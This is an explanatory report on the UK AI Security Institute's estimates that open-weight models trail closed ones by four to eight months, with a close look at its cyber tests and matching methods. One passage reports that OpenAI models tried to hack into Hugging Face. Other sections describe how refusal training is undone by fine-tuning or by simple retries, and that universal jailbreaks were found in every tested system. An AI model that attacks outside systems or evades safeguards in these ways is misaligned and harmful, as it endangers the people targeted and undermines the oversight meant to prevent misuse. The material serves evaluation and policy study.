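# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones: the UK AI Security Institute's estimates

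## Open-weight models, closed models and what the lag measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published two estimates of how many months the best downloadable models trail the best models that companies keep on their own servers. On 18 December 2025, *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an estimate of four to eight months. It used outside data on general ability: scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and measurements of how long a task a model can finish. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave an estimate of four to seven months. It used AISI's own tests, all on cyber security, from reverse engineering a program to attacking a simulated company network.

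The two ranges measure different abilities, so they don't show that the gap shrank by a month at its upper end. The July figure is better compared with an older cyber figure: in internal tests of downloadable models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, attributes another range, "five to seven months", to Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, who gave that estimate one month before AISI published its first analysis of the cyber gap.

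AISI tests models in biology and chemistry, but the posts it published up to late October 2026 give no lag for either. In July, it warned against applying its cyber result to other abilities. An estimate of how soon unprotected models will catch up would be most useful for biology, because AISI has seen companies strengthen their protections most against biological misuse.

### The institute behind the estimates

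The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), gave it a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. In July 2026, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* that responsibility for AISI would move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

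A security body has reason to test general-purpose models because the same skill can help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program helps the owner fix it and a thief exploit it. Without its own tests, a government would have to rely on what developers chose to disclose. AISI tests models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British authority on cyber defence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

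AISI does not say how its estimates should be used. DSIT, the department then responsible for AISI, stated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the December report was not meant to make policy recommendations. In July AISI urged cyber defenders to prepare, but it did not propose trade measures or limits on releases. Anyone who uses the estimate of "four to seven months" to justify such measures has to supply the reasoning that connects them.

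Comparing open and closed models also requires test results for both. Anyone can download the open models, but AISI's early access to closed ones depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, there were reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

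### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A language model is made up of a vast set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and so run and modify. AISI based its July estimate on two of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus models or OpenAI's GPT models, keeps the weights private, so users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls.

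"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". A model is open-weight if its parameters are freely available, but AISI's December report defined an open-source model as one whose code and training data are freely available too. AISI titled the report's chapter on the gap "Open-source models", yet elsewhere in the report it refers readers to that chapter for more on "open-weight" models. The strongest downloadable models of 2025, including DeepSeek's, were released without their training data, so a strict reading would exclude most of them from the comparison. The estimate of four to eight months is therefore best read as applying to open-weight models, the term AISI used throughout in July.

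AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) describes a continuum of access from fully closed to fully open, along which a developer can move in stages and observe what happens at each. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, that is, train them further on the customers' own examples, without releasing the weights. For the lag, a model counts as open-weight only from the day its weights become available for download.

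The frontier is the best performance any model has reached on a given measure by a given date, so a model can be at the frontier on general ability but below it on cyber. AISI has run cyber tests since 2023, and the most capable models on them have always been closed. The lag is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests.

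### Which safeguards survive a release

The lag matters because open-weight and closed models do not have the same protections. Most safeguards (measures against misuse) on a closed model work because every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can monitor use, run classifiers that catch dangerous requests or answers, ban accounts, fix weaknesses once someone has found them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. None of these measures work when a person runs downloaded weights on a private computer, because the requests never reach the developer.

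A developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights. AISI thinks this is worth doing because it protects against accidents and unskilled abusers, though anyone determined can switch it off.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and every copy of an open-weight model keeps that training. But anyone who has the weights can train the model again to remove the refusals. AISI reported in August 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes could undo even the fine-tuning methods that researchers had designed to resist tampering. Retraining is often unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks in 2026, mostly in reverse engineering, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a small number of times.

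A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. In October 2026, however, AISI reported that the same kind of filtering worked well on open-weight protein models but that further training might undo its effect.

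A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. It can remove the download page, which slows the spread, and publish a safer successor in the hope that users will switch, but existing copies remain and their owners can share them. A weakness in a downloaded copy therefore lasts as long as somebody keeps the file, whereas the developer can repair one in a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which several AISI researchers co-wrote, lists 16 unsolved technical problems in this area and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

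Closed models can be misused too. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks have become harder to find. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal activity with AI has so far involved closed models. That record probably understates the role of open-weight models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see what happens on their own services and publish reports about it, while nobody has a comparable view of a model on a private machine.

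### What open weights are good for

AISI describes the substantial benefits at similar length. An organisation can host an open-weight model on its own premises, so no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to a particular task and pays only for the computing it uses. The provider also cannot alter or retire the model, which matters to a hospital that has spent a year checking how the model handles its records.

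Open weights also benefit research, since some safety work, including part of that done by AISI's own Model Transparency team, is possible only with access to the weights. AISI also credits open weights with wider independent scrutiny, more people looking for faults, and a market less concentrated in a few companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI models tried to hack into it in July 2026.

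The benefits and risks of open weights largely come from the same property, which is that the provider cannot withdraw the model. A hospital can therefore count on keeping it, but an attacker can keep it too. This is why it matters when a particular ability becomes available in open weights, and why the argument over them is seldom about whether openness is good in general.

### Why the lag comes in months

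Tests produce scores, such as the share of tasks a model solves or the number of steps it completes in an attack. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, The Decoder reported. This 44-point difference is of little use to a head of security, because it is meaningful only on that test and doesn't show whether the models are a few months or three years of progress apart.

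Testers convert scores into months by finding an earlier closed model that matched the open-weight model's score and counting the time between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag on those tasks is four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, uses the same method and finds that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Lags in months are useful because people plan in months and can compare them across tests that have nothing else in common.

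Expressing the gap in months hides how large the difference in ability is. Closed models make more progress in five months when they are improving quickly, so the lag can stay the same while the difference in ability widens. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. Testers can calculate a lag only for a level that some open-weight model has already reached, and AISI said its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Using the estimate to predict when they will match Mythos Preview would add a forecast that AISI did not make.

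The lag estimate still informs decisions about how strongly to protect closed models and whether to release a model's weights. If open-weight models will have a dangerous skill within half a year, safeguards on the closed model give defenders roughly that much time to prepare. A developer or regulator considering a release needs to know its marginal risk, meaning what it would add to the models and tools already available, and that depends partly on how far the model trails the closed frontier.

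The third is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese AI developers. The lag is an imperfect measure of whether that policy works, even though the open-weight models in AISI's July comparison are Chinese and the closed ones American. AISI lists access to computing power among the things that will shape the gap, but also whether the developers of the leading open models keep publishing them. If a Chinese company stopped releasing its best weights, open-weight models would appear to fall further behind even if the company itself had lost no ground.

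## How the December 2025 report reached four to eight months

For the December estimate, AISI applied one matching rule to two sets of scores from other organisations. Exam-style questions gave a lag of about four months, and practical tasks, some of them hours long, gave about eight. The range is therefore two separate estimates, not a margin of error around one. AISI gave no error estimate for either figure, but called the eight months an upper bound.

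### The matching rule

AISI started from the closed models that had set a record on a given measure. For each record, it looked for the first open model to match or pass the score and counted the months between the two releases. (In July 2026 it instead started from an open model and looked back to the closed model it equalled.) Some records had no match by the third quarter of 2025, when the data ended, and AISI drew those as dotted lines on its charts.

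In an invented example of how the rule works, four closed models set records on a test, three open models follow, and someone calculates the lags in December 2025.

| Closed model | Released | Score | First open model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 40 | X, October 2024, score 43 | 9 months |
| B | June 2024 | 50 | Y, December 2024, score 52 | 6 months |
| C | December 2024 | 58 | Z, March 2025, score 60 | 3 months |
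| D | February 2025 | 70 | none yet | at least 10 months |

The latest matched pair, C and Z, gives a lag of three months, and the average of the three matched pairs is six. Both figures leave out D, the best closed model, which had gone ten months without a match by December 2025. Counting D's lag as ten months, the least it can be, raises the average to seven. If an open model first matches D in April 2026, D's lag will be 14 months and the average will be eight.

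Leaving out records that no open model has matched yet tends to pull the average lag down, because a recent record is included only if an open model caught up with it quickly. Counting the wait so far as the full lag would also be wrong, since a record set last week would then count as a lag of one week. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they count them as having survived at least until then.

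The rule uses scores only to decide which model is ahead, so doubling every score in the table would not change the lags. But a narrow miss can lengthen a lag by months. If Z had scored 57 instead of 60, C would have no match, and its lag would rise from three months to at least twelve. A single open release can also match several records at once. If X had scored 51, it would have matched both A and B, with lags of nine and four months.

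### Four months on the Artificial Analysis index

The lower figure uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models and ranks them. The index combines several benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. AISI used version 2.2, which had eight. Judging by the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these were:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions across many subjects
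- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many fields
- LiveCodeBench, problems from programming contests
- SciCode, programming for scientific problems
- AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition
- IFBench, which checks whether a model follows detailed instructions
- AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents

In every test in version 2.2 of the index, the model gets a question or a problem and returns an answer. None requires it to work through a job on a computer and recover from errors. Artificial Analysis used version 2.2 only from 6 August to 1 September 2025. The version that replaced it on 2 September added two tests that do require such work, one in a command-line terminal and one in customer service. The four-month figure that AISI published in December therefore came from a superseded version of the index.

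Artificial Analysis says it tests all models under identical conditions, with the same prompts and scoring. This makes the comparison between open and closed models fairer, since developers often choose flattering settings when they report their own results. It can't correct for developers training their models for the test.

By version 5.0, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis had dropped all eight benchmarks and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question set, so today's index scores can't simply be added to AISI's chart.

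### Eight months on METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR derives it.

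"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks from three sets. Of these, 97 are varied software tasks from HCAST that take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps of a software developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

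People with relevant experience then did most of the tasks while being timed, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it use tools. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure, using a pass mark that reflected human performance, and fitted a curve to each model's results. With natural logarithms the curve can be written as

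success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, which is why h is the 50 per cent horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86. The formula gives it an 80 per cent chance on a 12-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a five-hour one. That β is a realistic value, because Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time.

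The 2025 paper put the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. At that rate, it doubles a little more than once in eight months, so an open model eight months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long as the best closed model can.

The horizon is a shaky measure of what a model can do in real work, because it depends heavily on which people are timed. In one check on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers to fix the same issues. This matters much less for the lag. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the same open model would still be the first to catch a given closed one.

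Random error is a bigger concern, because a near miss can change a lag so much. Kwa and colleagues reported wide error bars on each model's horizon, but found that the errors are highly correlated between models, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. The order of two models is therefore more certain than the horizon of either, though it can still be wrong when they are close.

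AISI did not explain why eight months is an upper bound. The most likely reason is that METR tests only some models. Kwa and colleagues covered 12 frontier models and four just behind the frontier. If an open model that METR didn't test had matched a closed model's record earlier, the true lag would be shorter than the one on the chart.

However, that bound covers only the records that an open model had matched. The METR chart also has dotted lines for closed models that no open model had matched, and the longest readable wait among them is 6.2 months. The data ended no later than 30 September 2025, and the report came out on 18 December. Unless an open model caught up in between, that record had stood for almost nine months by publication, which is longer than AISI's upper bound of eight.

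### Which pair gives the headline

AISI does not say whether its headline figures are the latest matched pair or some kind of average. The labels on its two charts narrow this down. In order of the closed model's release, the lags in months are:

| Measure | Lags of matched pairs | Average of all pairs | Latest pair | AISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 18.2, 13.7, 7.5, 4.3, 5.7 | 9.9 | 5.7 | about 4 |
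| METR time horizon | 21.5, 13.7, 6.2, 4.3, 7.2, 8.0 | 10.2 | 8.0 | about 8 |

The eight-month figure fits the latest METR pair exactly, but the four-month figure fits the second-latest pair on the index rather than the latest, which is 5.7 months. Neither figure can be an average of all the pairs, which is about ten months on both measures. That average would be a poor guide to the gap in late 2025 because it includes lags that began with closed models from 2023.

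If AISI had quoted the latest pair both times, the range would have been about six to eight months. It may have had a reason for choosing four, but it gave none. The lower end of the December range is best read as the smallest lag on the chart, which open models reached once and had not repeated when the data ended.

### The trend up to late 2025

AISI's summary says the gap narrowed over the previous two years. But the chapter says only that it narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, and that its estimated size after that depends on the measure.

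On METR's measure, the labelled lag fell from 21.5 months to 4.3, then rose to 7.2 and 8.0. On the index, the lag also reached its low at 4.3 months, but then rose only to 5.7. Each chart has only one or two pairs after the low, so a single surprising score could account for the rise.

The earlier fall from 21.5 months may overstate how steadily the gap narrowed. When one strong open model passes several old records at once, the oldest record gets the longest lag and the newest the shortest, so the effect of one model looks like steady narrowing on the chart. It is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from this, since AISI chose not to name the models on its charts.

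AISI said the future of the gap was uncertain, and listed the amount of data needed to train a frontier model as one of the things that could affect it. It said it was working on a more exact estimate that would combine several sources.

### Why the two measures disagree

AISI suggested two reasons for the difference between four and eight months but tested neither. Developers who are not in the lead may train harder for the popular benchmarks in the index, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Or open models may be worse at long tasks that they have to do on their own, which would lengthen the lag on METR's measure.

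AI companies have a motive to train their models to the benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from the index in January 2026, VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. But the companies with the best closed models market themselves too. AISI's suggestion holds only if the developers of open models train to the benchmarks more than their rivals do, and neither dataset measures that. METR's tasks could also be trained for. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, and that reinforcement learning, or training by rewarding success, works best on such tasks.

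AISI's cyber results provide a better test, because AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and developers would find it hard to train for them. Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months on those tests, while the index gave a lag of four to six months over roughly the same period. The cyber tasks were short and self-contained, so weakness on long tasks can't fully explain the longer lag. The index may have overstated open models' abilities, or open models may be worse at cyber tasks than at exam questions, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

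The evidence on long tasks is more direct, though it comes from 2026 and only from cyber. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a lag of four to five months on short cyber tasks and about seven months on simulated attacks on whole networks. These two results come from the same tester and the same subject and differ mainly in task length, whereas the index and METR's tasks differ in almost every respect. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer scenarios, and AISI can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Even so, AISI's suggestion about long tasks has better support than the one about benchmarks.

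AISI compared open and closed models at a 50 per cent success rate, but a comparison at 80 per cent would also help. Two models that each complete hour-long tasks half the time can have different values of β, so one may be much less dependable than the other on 20-minute tasks. If open models are the less dependable ones, as one might expect from the long-task explanation, their lag at 80 per cent would be longer than eight months.

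METR may have tested fewer open models than Artificial Analysis did, which could explain some of the difference between four and eight months. Testing fewer would make METR's lags longer even if open models were equally good at both kinds of task. AISI did not list this explanation, but its description of eight months as an upper bound allows for it.

### What the estimate leaves out

By December 2025 AISI had spent two years testing more than 30 systems for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and cyber, but it used none of those results to estimate the lag. METR's tasks include some cyber work but are mostly software engineering, and the index is mostly academic questions and programming.

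The choice of tests matters for the decisions people most want to make with the estimate. In the same report, AISI described an experiment in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. A biosecurity official would like to know when an open-weight model will offer the same help, but cannot work that out from a four-month lag on mathematics, programming and science exams or an eight-month lag on software tasks.

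Even for software, the estimate covers only tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on other tasks of the same length. They found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slower. AISI's charts do not show whether open models lose more than closed ones on messy tasks.

AISI also wrote that the report as a whole is not a forecast and that it aims to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models. AISI covered the gap between open and closed models in a short chapter near the end and left it out of *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a companion post on the headline results. In that post, AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. On 12 October 2026, its home page still linked to the December edition, alongside its newer cyber analysis.

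## How the July 2026 cyber tests reached four to seven months

For its second estimate, dated 17 July 2026, AISI gave two open-weight models the same cyber exercises that earlier closed models had attempted. It then found the closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates. The better of the two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trailed by a little over four months on exercises in single skills and by almost seven months on a simulated attack on a company network.

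### The two open-weight models

AISI tested two open-weight models that looked likely to lead on cyber when they came out, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. The lag runs to 16 June, when anyone could download the model.

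Testing only the likely leaders suits the purpose, since one strong downloadable model is enough to make an ability available to everyone. But if AISI overlooked an open-weight model that was better at cyber than GLM-5.2, the real lag was probably shorter. In its own assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though this supports AISI's choice only indirectly because it covers general ability.

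AISI left out Kimi K3 because Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later.

### Matching backwards from the open model

AISI measured lags forward from record-setting closed models in December, but back from each open model in July. The lags below use the July method and count 30.4 days to a month.

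| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Days between releases | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 131 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Network attack | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 204 | 6.7 |
| V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 151 | 5.0 |
| V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | Network attack | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | 207 | At least 6.8 |

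Rounding GLM-5.2's two lags gives "four to seven months", and V4-Pro's five months on narrow tasks falls inside that range. AISI gave no lag for V4-Pro on the network attack, but Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, did better on it, which implies a lag of at least about seven months. AISI also describes Sonnet 4.5 as behind the best cyber models of its day. If that was true of the network attack too, some closed model had passed V4-Pro's level even earlier, and the lag was longer than seven months.

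AISI's summary applies the four-to-seven-month range to both models, but V4-Pro's result on the network does not support this. The range is better read as the lag of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on two kinds of test. That lag is more useful for most purposes, because an attacker can choose which model to download.

Matching forwards and matching backwards can give different answers when an open model's score falls between those of two closed ones. Suppose closed models scored 50 in June and 58 in December, and an open model scored 52 the following March. Under the December 2025 rule, the open model caught up with the June model after nine months. Looking back for the nearest score also gives a lag of nine months, but looking back for the first closed model that did at least as well leads to December and a lag of three months. AISI looked for comparable performance, which is closer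 to the nearest-score version, and gave no rule for how close two scores had to be.

Backward matching is also coarse, because it can only give dates when a closed model came out. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days, or 2.4 months, apart, which is the whole difference between GLM-5.2's two lags. If GLM-5.2's true level on the network attack was between those of the two Opus models, the method would have rounded it to one or the other.

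Starting from the open model gives every open release a lag at once, with no need to decide how to treat records that no open model has matched. But it also leaves those records out of the result. Mythos Preview's large lead on cyber, for example, has no effect on GLM-5.2's lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so on charts like those AISI drew in December, it would have appeared as an unmatched record, already more than three months old when the July estimate came out.

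A lag calculated this way is also fixed on the day the open model is released. If GLM-5.2 remains the best open-weight model for another six months, its lag on narrow tasks will still be 4.3 months, although defenders will have had much longer to use closed models of that standard. By 17 July, Opus 4.6 was already 5.3 months old and Opus 4.5 was 7.7 months old.

### Seventy narrow tasks

A narrow task is a self-contained exercise in one security skill, such as reverse engineering, cryptography, or finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the capture-the-flag format. The model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, so there is little doubt about whether it succeeded.

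AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them:

| Level | Tasks in the July comparison | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | A data analyst or engineer with little security knowledge |
| Apprentice | 25 | One to three years in security |
| Practitioner | 19 | Three to ten years, for example a ransomware developer |
| Expert | 8 | Ten years or more |

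AISI used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks so that it could compare the new models with older ones. Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When V4-Pro refused a task, AISI tried again, so a refusal didn't simply count as a lack of skill. The score is the average success rate.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released on the same day, so the four-month figure doesn't depend on a single company's model. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5.

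AISI deliberately keeps the token limit low, at 2.5 million. As AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a fixed limit makes results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. But the scores understate what models can do with more tokens and better supporting software.

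A low token limit would make open models look closer to closed ones than they are if closed models gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger limits. It checked for this by running all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the usual limit, and each open model still matched the same closed models. That is good evidence that the limit did not produce the four-month figure. However, AISI did not give the scores from this check, and with so many tokens, two models may both solve nearly every task and score alike even if one is much better.

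GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. An open model could reach a similar average by doing better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. The average mostly reflects the easier levels, since 43 of the 70 tasks are non-expert or apprentice level and only eight are expert level.

The eight expert-level tasks are too few to show that two models are equally good. In its December report, AISI treated each task as one observation and calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the standard error is about six percentage points with 70 tasks and almost 19 with eight. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Even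 so, a real difference of ten points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on expert tasks could easily go unnoticed.

The narrow suite also gives some idea of how much ability a four-month lag represents. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model 4.3 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best closed model. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released before GLM-5.2, were well above the trend, so the difference in June was probably larger.

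Those two models are also close to the limit of what the suite can measure. AISI estimates that six tasks in the full suite would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Once open-weight models reach that level, the narrow tasks will no longer show which closed model the open-weight models match.

### The Last Ones

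The seven-month figure comes from a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network that a model must attack without help. It has about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections of the network. Experts placed weaknesses in it that form a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

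The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. The network has no active defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. Models get credit for each step even if they don't finish the attack. In AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten runs. By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the range.

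On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. It then stalled and ended up at about the level of Opus 4.5. If the range had stopped at step 11, GLM-5.2's lag on the network would have been 2.4 months shorter, at 4.3 months, the same as on narrow tasks.

The result also depends on how well AISI had measured the older closed models. In April, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had only five runs each at the full 100 million tokens, because most of their runs had stopped at ten million. These two models set the longest lags, and five runs each would have been little evidence for them. The July chart shows the average of ten runs for each model, except where it marks a best attempt, so AISI seems to have added runs for both.

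### Why the network result is weaker evidence

AISI puts less weight on the network attack than on the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It had only two ranges in May. In July it said results on its other ranges were broadly consistent, but it published figures only for The Last Ones. Ten runs on one network show fairly well how far a model usually gets on that network, but not whether the models would rank in the same order on a different one.

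The design of a range makes this worse. The steps form a chain, so one hard step can keep a model from reaching the later ones. If two models get stuck at step 12, they get the same score, even if one could do 20 of the remaining 21 steps and the other could do none of them.

The count of completed steps also does not show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the attack.

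AISI had run into this problem in April with another range, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT section, so the test gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. A later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

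One way to find the cause would be to start GLM-5.2 at step 12, where it stalled, with everything it should have collected by then. If it completed the step, the trouble would lie in sustaining a long attack, and if it still failed, it would probably lack the skill. AISI's December report included a similar test for an earlier range, showing how models performed on each of three flags in isolation. AISI has not published such a test for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones.

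Which end of the four-to-seven-month range is more relevant depends partly on whether GLM-5.2 lacks the necessary skills or has them but loses track of the plan. If it loses track, a human attacker who follows the plan could make up for much of the weakness, and four months would be the better guide to what that person can do with the model. If it lacks the skills, the person would have to supply them. For attacks with no human involved, the network result is the relevant one in either case, though the evidence for it is thinner.

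The seven-month lag also applies only to an easy target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes that target, The Last Ones, as a "small, weakly defended company network". By then AISI had built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, never did. Two models that both come close to finishing the easier network can therefore be far apart on a harder one, and the July estimate does not cover well-defended networks.

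### What the tests cost

AISI also compared the cost of running the open models with that of the closed models they had roughly matched, using the prices developers advertise for their own services.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price divided by open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 | 1.8 |
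| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | V4-Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

The prices for a network run are for equal numbers of tokens, but the models did not get equally far with them. V4-Pro's run costs $1.19, but V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, let alone Opus 4.5. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 is fairer because they got about equally far, and GLM-5.2 costs a little over half as much.

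The prices per task cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, so they are prices for equal results. They exclude tasks that a model sometimes fails, where a cheaper model may need several attempts and lose some of its price advantage.

The dollar amounts per task are hard to interpret, so the ratios between models are more informative. At the network run's average of 85 cents per million tokens, one attempt that uses the full 2.5 million would cost about $2 with Opus 4.6, far less than $15.17. AISI may have priced the runs with the larger limit, added up several attempts, or paid more per token on short tasks, but it doesn't say.

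AISI cautions that the real cost of the computing may differ from the advertised price, because it did not use the developers' services to run the open models. Open-weight models are generally hard to price because several companies can host the same model at different prices, and someone who runs it on their own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead.

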